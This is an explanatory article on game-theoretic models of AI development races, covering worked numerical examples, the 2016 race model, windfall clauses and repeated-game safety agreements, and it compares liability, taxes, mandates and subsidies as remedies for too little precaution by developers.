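# Safety agreements, liability, taxes, mandates and subsidies as remedies in models of AI races

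## How a race lowers precaution, and five remedies

A race model is a formal model in which rivals gain from being first and precaution slows them down. Precaution is anything a developer does that lowers the chance of disaster but takes money or time, such as testing longer before a release or using computing power for safety research instead of training the next system. Economists and computer scientists build race models of artificial intelligence (AI) companies because they suspect that each company takes less precaution than the companies would choose together, and that even this joint choice would be less than is best for everybody. If they are right, better judgement inside the companies will not solve the problem, because each company may already be responding sensibly to its situation. Safety agreements among the companies, liability for harm, taxes, legal mandates and subsidies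 are five ways to change that situation.

Models of AI races grew out of economists' work on patent races, which began around 1980. Loury, Dasgupta, Stiglitz and others studied how hard rival firms push their research when they compete to develop a new technology. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this history in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and their own AI model adds a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that any one developer's research can create and all developers suffer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016, in which the wish to finish first leads developers to sacrifice safety.

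By 2026 people in the AI industry were describing their own position in similar terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments reason the same way about each other. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

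Such statements are open to doubt. In the same September article, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. But a race model can explain why a firm might sincerely call for rules even if it isn't public-spirited. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. A firm in that position may welcome a rule that binds everyone, because it would no longer need to cut corners to keep up.

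Outside the models, there is less direct evidence than the confidence of the public debate suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may" suffer a competitive disadvantage, for instance by losing market share while they test a model for longer. They also find little evidence on whether the voluntary safety measures adopted by several developers work over the long term.

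Competition does not always reduce precaution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, lists incentives, liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the things that can alter the outcome. Competition can even delay release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide when to release a technology that may prove unsafe. If their technologies are similar and testing before release is not very informative, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from what happens to the other. Both then release later than they would if they maximized their joint profit. Race models therefore describe the conditions under which competition leads firms to rush, and a remedy is worthwhile only where those conditions hold.

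### Nash equilibrium and two benchmarks

Race models predict behaviour by finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. All the players may prefer another combination of choices but be unable to reach it, because each would gain by departing from that combination.

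Some races have more than one equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two developers each choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, and an unsafe developer risks losing its entire payoff. If that risk is below about 52 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria, because each developer does best to match what it expects its rival to do. A credible promise might then be enough to move two firms from the unsafe equilibrium to the safe one. In a race whose only equilibrium is unsafe, a promise has no effect unless something also changes the payoffs.

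Equilibrium precaution can be judged too low against either of two benchmarks. The joint-profit benchmark is the precaution that maximizes the firms' combined payoff, as a single owner of all the firms would choose. It ignores consumers' gains and outside harm, meaning disaster losses that fall on people other than the racing firms. The social optimum is the precaution that maximizes total benefits minus all costs and harms, whoever bears them.

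The joint-profit benchmark helps show which problems AI companies have a common interest in fixing. If racing falls short of joint profit, the companies are hurting themselves and would all benefit from a remedy. They have no such common interest in closing a gap between joint profit and the social optimum, so pressure to close it has to come from outside. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures racing against joint profit and warns that this benchmark is not a social optimum, because it omits consumers' gains and losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. Choi and colleagues compare racing with joint profit, and then joint profit with the social optimum.

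### A two-firm example

A small numerical example makes these ideas exact. Its round numbers are invented, not estimated from the AI industry, so they can't be used to judge the size of real risks. Readers can redo the sums by hand and apply each remedy to the same case.

Two identical firms, i and j, compete for a prize worth V = 100. Each chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (the most possible). Four things then determine what firm i can expect:

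- It wins the prize with probability 1/2 − k(s_i − s_j), where k = 0.2. Equal precaution gives even odds. A firm that takes no precaution against a rival that takes the maximum wins with probability 0.7.
- Its precaution costs it c·s_i²/2, where c = 100. Small measures are cheap, and each further step costs more than the last.
- It causes a disaster with probability q(1 − s_i), where q = 0.1. The rival causes one with probability q(1 − s_j).
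- Every disaster, whoever causes it, costs each firm h = 300 and outsiders another 300. The total harm per disaster is H = 900.

Firm i's expected payoff is therefore

V·[1/2 − k(s_i − s_j)] − c·s_i²/2 − h·q·[(1 − s_i) + (1 − s_j)].

Published models are similar to the example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has two players and a safety level between 0 and 1, where 1 means a moratorium, but its chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In Gan's model, laboratories compete on arrival dates, and only the differences between those dates affect their odds. Similarly, only the difference in precaution matters in the example, so an equal increase in precaution by both firms changes neither firm's odds.

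Now suppose firm i raises its precaution by one hundredth. Its chance of the prize falls by 0.002, which costs it 0.2 on average. Its chance of causing a disaster falls by 0.001, which saves it 0.3. The extra effort costs it roughly s_i: about 0.1 if its precaution stands at 0.10, about 0.9 if it stands at 0.90. The firm goes on adding precaution for as long as the 0.3 it saves exceeds the 0.2 it forgoes plus the cost of the effort, and it stops where the effort costs 0.1. In symbols, the racing level is

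s = (qh − kV)/c = (30 − 20)/100 = 0.10.

This formula does not include the rival's choice, so each firm does best at 0.10 whatever the other does. The race therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both firms choose 0.10.

Next, put both firms under one owner. The 0.2 that firm i forgoes when it slows down is now 0.2 that firm j gains, and the owner is indifferent between them. The contest for the prize drops out of the calculation. What remains is the saving from fewer disasters, and the owner counts it at both firms, 0.3 at each. The joint-profit level is

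s = 2qh/c = 60/100 = 0.60.

For the social optimum, add the 0.3 that outsiders save:

s = qH/c = 90/100 = 0.90.

Society does not want s = 1 even here, because the last steps of precaution cost more than the harm they prevent.

When both firms choose precaution level s, the total value of the outcome is the prize minus both firms' precaution costs and the expected harm: 100 − 100s² − 180(1 − s). This value is highest at s = 0.90, and the welfare loss at any other level is 100(s − 0.9)². The loss is 64 when the firms race and 9 when they maximize joint profit.

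| Outcome | Precaution s | Expected number of disasters | Expected payoff of each firm | Outsiders' expected loss | Welfare loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.10 | 0.18 | −4.5 | 54 | 64 |
| Joint profit | 0.60 | 0.08 | 8 | 24 | 9 |
| Social optimum | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 6 | 0 |

Both firms lose money by racing, and each would earn 8 if both chose 0.60, but they do not reach this outcome on their own. If firm j chooses 0.60 and firm i stays at 0.10, firm i wins the prize with probability 0.6 and expects to earn 20.5, while firm j expects to lose 17. Each firm does better by being less careful, whether or not the other is careful. The example is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

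The firms race despite the negative payoff because they would lose more by quitting. A firm that quit would win nothing and would still suffer from its rival's disasters. With the rival at 0.10, it would lose 27 on average. Even if the rival, now sure of the prize, became more careful and moved to 0.30, the firm would lose 21, compared with 4.5 if it stayed in. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive a similar result in their own model, where beyond a critical number of firms, the firms race although reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that firms race "because other firms are racing." A disaster would also hit a firm that had stayed out of the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

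### Three reasons for the missing precaution

Precaution is 0.10 under racing and 0.90 at the social optimum, and each step of the derivation accounts for part of the 0.80 gap.

The contest effect is the part of a firm's gain from speed that it takes from its rival, since someone wins the prize anyway. It lowers precaution by kV/c = 0.20. Without it, two separate firms would each choose 0.30. The rival's ignored loss lowers precaution by qh/c = 0.30, because firm j loses 300 in each disaster firm i causes and firm i has no reason to count that loss. Outside harm accounts for the remaining 0.30, because outsiders also lose 300 in each disaster and neither firm counts it. The first two effects explain why racing firms take less precaution than would maximize their joint profit, and outside harm explains why the joint-profit level is still below the social optimum.

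These three amounts add up in any order because the example is so simple, but in richer models they may not. Gan splits the racing incentive in a comparable way and gets very different shares for the contest depending on which force he removes first. Even in this example, the amounts add up only for precaution, not for welfare. The welfare loss grows with the square of the shortfall in precaution, so the first improvements reduce it much more than the last, and a remedy that adds little to others could still be well worth having on its own. Removing the contest effect from the original race reduces the welfare loss from 64 to 36, while removing it last, when precaution is already 0.70, reduces the loss from 4 to 0.

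The joint-profit outcome comes close to the optimum, leaving a welfare loss of 9 out of an original 64, only because outsiders bear no more than a third of the harm. In the disasters that worry most people who write about advanced AI, outsiders would surely bear a far higher share. A remedy that only brought firms to the joint-profit outcome would then leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Five remedies, and what each could correct

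A safety agreement is a promise among the firms to take a stated level of precaution or to slow down together. A court or a state may enforce it. Otherwise it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each firm prefers to keep it, perhaps because its rivals will punish a breach. Penalties for a breach, whether from rivals or a public authority, are called sanctions. An agreement could in principle correct the contest effect and the rival's ignored loss, which together account for 0.50 of the 0.80 gap, since both are harms the firms do to each other. It gives the firms no reason to take more precaution than maximizes their joint profit, because outsiders are not parties to the agreement and the firms would have to pay for any precaution taken on outsiders' behalf.

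Strict liability requires a firm to pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless, while negligence, the main alternative, requires payment only if the firm fell short of reasonable care. A firm that must compensate everyone its disasters injure will treat their losses as its own. Strict liability could therefore correct for outside harm and, if the rival can also claim damages, for the rival's ignored loss, which would again close in principle 0.60 of the gap. The contest effect remains, because the firm is liable for disasters but does not have to compensate a rival for beating it to the prize. In practice, a firm may also be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes), and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. Bengio and colleagues add that AI harms can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application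 builders, deployers and users.

A Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax on a harmful activity, set to the expected harm it imposes on others. A government might levy it on a risky training run or on the computing power used for one. The firm pays in advance, whether or not a disaster follows, so the charge does not depend on the firm's ability to pay afterwards. In principle, it corrects the same two parts of the gap as strict liability, which are the loss to the rival that the firm ignores and the harm to outsiders. A government could set the charge higher to cancel the contest effect as well, but it would then need to know how much a firm gains from a head start as well as how dangerous the firm's work is.

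A minimum standard legally requires a firm to reach a certain level of precaution or safety before it trains or releases a system. A standard set at the socially optimal level could close the entire gap. Firms would be as eager to be first as before, but they could not lawfully cut precaution below the required level to get there. A firm that is cautious on its own may fall behind, whereas complying with a standard puts no firm at a disadvantage because its rival must comply too. For the standard to work, the authority must pick the right level, define it in terms an inspector can check, and catch violations. A firm may also meet the standard but cut back on precautions it omits.

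A subsidy for precaution is a public payment that makes precaution cheaper for the firm. It outweighs the three reasons for haste with money, without removing them, and a large enough subsidy could raise precaution to any level, including the social optimum. Taxpayers pay for it, and the government has to be able to tell precaution from other research, which is not easy when safety work also makes a system more capable and so faster to market.

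Because these remedies address different problems, they can be combined. Choi and colleagues outline a combination with two steps. The first is to design liability so that the firms' joint interest matches society's. The second is to align each firm's own interest with the joint one by reducing the first-mover advantage and the technical similarity of the firms' systems. They concede that policymakers may have few ways to take the second step, so they think direct regulation based on risk assessment may be warranted.

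### What the example leaves out

In the two-firm example, the prize is worth 100 whoever wins it and whenever it arrives, so speed has no social benefit and every remedy that raises precaution toward 0.90 looks good. In reality, people may benefit from getting useful AI sooner, which would lower the socially optimal level of precaution. If the gains were large enough, that optimum could fall below the level that maximizes joint profit, and firms acting together would be too cautious. These gains also complicate liability, because a firm that pays for all the harm it does but captures only part of the benefit has too little reason to release anything. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm's timing matches society's if the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' gains to its profit. Firms allowed to coordinate on safety might also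 be tempted to coordinate on prices, which the example leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh note a related worry among critics of the 2026 proposals, that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbent firms and their profits.

The example assumes two equal firms for simplicity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the symmetric two-player race standard in this kind of modelling, but grants that the real race may have many more participants, including private companies and smaller states. Adding firms changes the result because each firm's disasters then harm more rivals whose losses it ignores. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. The example also assumes that neither firm is ahead, although a laggard may have quite different reasons to gamble from a leader.

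In the two-firm example, both firms choose once, at the same time, so neither can respond to its rival or preempt it by acting earlier than it would like for fear that the rival will act first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and mutual restraint can sometimes last without outside help. Each firm's best level of precaution in the two-firm example is also the same whatever its rival does, so a firm that slows down gives its rival no reason to follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, expect competitors to slow down if one company can convincingly commit itself to a slower and safer course. Estimates of the value of unilateral restraint based on the two-firm numbers are therefore probably too low.

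In the example, both firms and any government that steps in know every number. Real developers know things about their own systems that rivals and regulators do not. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. Choi and colleagues cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which an ordinary Pigouvian tax fails to produce the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks.

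Finally, the winner in the example collects its prize even if a disaster happens, and every firm survives to bear its loss of 300 or pay damages. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Under that assumption, a firm with a lot to lose has its own reason to hold back, but after a disaster it would have nothing left to pay damages with.

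## The 2016 race model and sharing the winner's prize

In the two-firm example, the rivals are equally able and know everything about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who differ in ability and don't know everything about each other. It first circulated as a technical report and was published as a journal article in 2016. Later papers have extended the model in several directions, and one extension adds a remedy.

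Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score always wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers build nothing, so their carelessness matters only because it pressures the winner to take fewer precautions.

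The maximum ability, µ, measures how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 4, this makes up for an ability gap of a quarter of the full range. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping enough precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from a winner-take-all market as well as from ill will.

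In this model, the only drawback of precaution is that it sets a team back in the race. If every team chose total safety, the most capable team would still win and there would be no disaster. The joint-profit benchmark and the social optimum are therefore both s = 1, unlike in the two-firm example.

### Three information settings

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know.

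With no information, a team knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, both at safety level s = 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e = 0.5, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so s = 0.5 is the equilibrium. With n teams, the formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

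With private information, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams are safer, and the most capable team always wins.

With public information, everyone knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety is s_top, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s_top − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI works. If it stays behind, it expects a payoff of (1 − e)·s_top. Overtaking is not worthwhile if the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if the gap is at least e. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

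Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. Armstrong and colleagues plot it as curves, and their formulas give these values:

| Maximum capability µ | Teams | Enmity e | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
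| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Increasing the enmity between teams (e) never makes the race safer, and increasing the weight on capability (µ) never makes it more dangerous. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when information is private and µ is high. In that setting, going from two teams to five at e = 0.5 lowers the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

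Ignorance is always safest, but whether private or public information is second safest depends on the case. Under private information, a race is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, it is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, and that remains fairly common.

Armstrong and colleagues took this as a reason to favour building trust between groups, merging teams, and directing research towards approaches where risk-taking gains little. They were more hesitant about sharing information. They thought teams might share more when enmity and the weight of capability are both low and otherwise keep their knowledge to themselves, but noted that secrecy could undermine the trust an agreement needs.

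### When rivals learn where they stand

The case for secrecy rests partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a contest that involves luck. The two competitors are states, and a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2016 model.

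Publishing capabilities then makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, because the laggard has little to gain from recklessness, but makes them cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In the main numerical case, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Their earlier summary, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, corrects the 2016 finding by limiting it to races with high decisiveness, the only ones where public information is more dangerous than private. Even there the difference can be tiny. For the same µ and e, the 2016 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent in both settings.

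Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles without proving it, and the United States, believing itself behind, quickly built more. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A credible disclosure might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed two close rivals where they stood and set off the space race. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. A regulator deciding whether AI companies should publish their capabilities would have to guess which side of the threshold the industry is on.

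*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets outsiders prepare defences, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has advanced, since advanced projects produce such findings more often. The rival may then speed up to catch up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

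In Ding's model, over a wide range, a larger public reward for warnings brings out more of them but also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. If there is no outside reward and a laboratory warns only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings still lower the total risk, because the laboratory would not otherwise accept the disadvantages of publishing. With a reward, the laboratory may warn for the money, so its warnings are no longer certain to lower the total risk.

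### What a windfall clause does to the race

In the 2016 model, enmity looks like the risk factor that is easiest to change by contract, because losing is less painful if the winner has to share its prize. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI, mainly to distribute the gains fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the 2016 model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

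The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Firms may not value the donation as highly as money of their own, so the model includes a "donation enmity", written d here. At d = 0 a firm likes the donation as much as keeping the prize, and at d = 1 it considers the donation no better than a disaster. The winner's expected payoff becomes s(1 − τd), and a loser's becomes s_top[(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]. Both the winner and the losers now benefit from the donated part, so the firms compete over less. They behave exactly as if their enmity had fallen from e to

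e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Under public information the leader's safety is Δ divided by this smaller number. Bova and colleagues work through a case with two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5. Setting d at 0.2 as an example, their formulas give:

| Share pledged τ | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 22% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
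| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The firms gain from giving away the whole prize because a prize they share with charity is worth more to them than one that a disaster may destroy. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic pledged only 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI was exploring ways to share its wealth. The companies presented these plans as a response to disruption of jobs and livelihoods. By the model's numbers, a pledge the size of Anthropic's would do very little to slow a race.

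In the worked case, a full pledge leaves both firms better off only if d is no higher than about 0.42, so each firm must value the donated prize at least 58 per cent as much as a prize it keeps. With five firms the limit rises to 0.67, because the race without a clause is so dangerous that the firms have more to gain from ending it. Bova and colleagues find this encouraging, but it is still a lot to ask of a company that maximizes profit. At d = 1, where a firm places no value on the donation, the effective enmity is e and the clause changes nothing. This is because a firm loses only its payoff from the race in a disaster, so the pledge reduces what it could win and what it could lose in the same proportion.

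The result differs in the two-firm example, because there each firm loses 300 in a disaster whatever happens to the prize. If the winner donates a share τ of the 100 prize, the racing level of precaution rises to 0.10 + 0.20τ, even if the firms care nothing for the donation. A full pledge therefore removes the contest effect and raises precaution to 0.30, but no higher, because each firm still ignores its rival's loss and the harm to outsiders. The firms would refuse to sign unless each valued the donated 100 at 42 or more, because each would give up an expected 50 and save much less.

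Splitting the prize equally between the two firms would also raise precaution to 0.30 and each firm's expected payoff from −4.5 to 3.5, without either firm having to be generous. An equal split likewise ends the premature deployment of AI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Competition authorities might well object to rivals pooling their profits.

### Holdouts and broken promises

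If only one firm in the two-firm example pledges its whole prize, it moves to 0.30 while its rival stays at 0.10. The rival now wins 54 per cent of the time and suffers fewer disasters, so its expected payoff rises from −4.5 to 5.5. Each firm would therefore like the other to sign alone. The firm that signs may also struggle to raise money, since investors can expect higher returns from a competitor that keeps its windfall.

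Bova and colleagues deal with holdouts by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. If a firm refuses, the original race goes ahead, so the firm can't free-ride on the others. This works for a known, fixed set of rivals, but it gives each of them a veto, so a single firm abroad could block the clause for everyone by refusing to sign.

Broken promises are harder to deal with. A winner that already has its prize is better off keeping it whenever d is above zero. If the firms expect this, their enmity returns to 0.5 and the risk in the worked case to 23 per cent, whatever they have signed. If they all think there is an even chance that the clause will bind, a full pledge works like a half pledge and leaves a risk of 13 per cent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with an enormous windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They reply that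 firms have so much to gain from a working clause that they will look for credible ways to commit. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't identify a method that would succeed.

They are more confident that firms would not back out midway, after learning one another's capabilities. This seems right in a close race. With d = 0.2, a leader whose safety would otherwise be 0.6 can reach full safety by pledging 45 per cent, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91. But in 56 per cent of races in the worked case, the leader turns out to be at least 0.5 ahead, so it is fully safe without a clause and its pledge only costs it money. If it withdrew, safety would not suffer, but the good causes would lose their donation.

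The 2016 model ends with the race, so it can't show whether the winner would pay. Fudenberg and Koh class it as a static game, in which firms decide only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams cutting safety little by little as each responds to the others, but their equations contain only the end point of that process. In the model, no team can watch a rival's precautions, slow down on condition that the rival does too, or punish a breach later, and there is no court to enforce a contract. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but nothing in their model would make the teams keep such an agreement.

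## Agreements that firms keep without outside enforcement

Firms that interact only once have no reason to keep a promise to each other. If they will interact again, each can hold back on the condition that the other does too, and a safety agreement may become self-enforcing. Whether it does depends mainly on how soon a firm learns that its rival has broken the agreement, and on how much of the race is left by then.

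### Repeated play in the two-firm example

Suppose the two firms in the example play the game repeatedly, with a new prize of 100 each period. They agree to choose 0.60, the level that maximizes their joint profit. They also agree that if either firm cheats, both will return to 0.10 permanently, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. Each firm earns 8 per period while both comply. A firm that secretly drops to 0.10 earns 20.5 per period until its rival finds out, and −4.5 per period afterwards.

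Whether cheating is profitable depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It is below 1 because firms prefer money sooner and the race may end before the next period. If the rival finds out after one period, cheating earns a firm an extra 12.5 once and costs it 12.5 in every later period. Those losses are worth 12.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.5.

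If cheating takes T periods to detect, a firm that cheats collects the extra 12.5 in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 0.5. A payoff that arrives after the lag must therefore be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. This requires a discount factor of at least 0.71 for a lag of two periods and 0.84 for a lag of four. A firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and expects the race to go on indefinitely, would keep the agreement with a lag of up to about seven years. A firm that sees an even chance of the race ending within six months would keep it only if the lag were no more than six months, even if it did not otherwise discount the future.

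If the lag is too long for the firms to keep this agreement, they may still be able to keep a more modest one. A firm that promises a precaution of 0.40 gains only 4.5 per period by dropping to 0.10, so that promise is easier to keep. In this example, the highest precaution the firms can sustain is 0.10 + δ^T. If δ^T is 0.3, they can sustain 0.40, which reduces the welfare loss from 64 to 25.

By the same formula, firms with a δ^T of 0.8 could sustain the social optimum of 0.90. But even if their agreement were perfectly stable, they would agree to only 0.60, because they ignore harm to outsiders.

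Real firms would also probably punish a breach less harshly than the grim trigger does, because both would earn more by forgiving it and starting again. A firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Milder punishments are more credible, but they deter cheating only when firms are more patient.

### When the prize can be won only once

Somebody may win a race to AGI for good, so a model with a new prize in every period describes it poorly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models such a race between two countries. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and gives less weight to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with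 probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better odds and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the threshold is c = 16. Above the threshold, a country will keep to the baseline without a threat of punishment if it trusts its rival to do the same. But mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because one accelerating country imposes the full cost on both, so the other saves nothing by holding back.

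Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If a country's income before then doesn't depend on its pace, their formulas imply that a grim trigger sustains the agreement when c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B), where p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the current round. With a 10 per cent chance of arrival per round, c need only exceed 1.6 in the example above. The threshold rises back to 16 as arrival becomes certain, because there will be no later round in which to punish a country that breaks the agreement. The agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far away.

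Much of the political argument over a pause is about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That warning assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and the essay replies that racing is not always a country's best choice. A discussion of the online post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that both sides may prefer a race to a pause if disaster is very unlikely and the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing. Neither would then want an agreement. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that acceleration always leaves the two countries worse off together. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and this condition may be harder to meet.

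### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and tries to explain why such an agreement is hard to reach.

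In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning profits from what it has built. Its profits are higher the further its own technology has advanced, and lower the further its rival's has. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The chance of this at any moment depends on the most advanced technology so far, and the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

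Because stopping is permanent, a firm that has stopped can't punish its rival by resuming the race, so a grim trigger is impossible. An agreement can hold only if the rival sees the stop and then wants to stop too. A little more development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but adds a risk of losing them all. A firm wants to keep developing as long as the percentage gain is larger than the added risk.

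If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, the technology frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything, which Fudenberg and Koh call the monopoly benchmark. The upper limit is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stay where it is. A firm that sees its rival stop there will stop too. Both firms know this, so neither has a reason to go further. The argument extends to any number of firms, each relying on the next to follow.

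In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms split a growing prize, and a technological lead increases a firm's share. For one set of their illustrative values (β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4), their formulas give:

| Where development ends | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit benchmark | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

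The lower limit is above the joint-profit benchmark because even a rival with no technology holds part of the market in this example, which leaves some market share to take. At these values there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper limit and stop together. Even with perfect coordination and instant detection, they then run a 78 per cent risk of ruin. In the repeated game, patient firms could reach the joint-profit benchmark. Here, if a firm stopped at 1.0, its rival would continue and take its customers, and the firm would have no way to respond.

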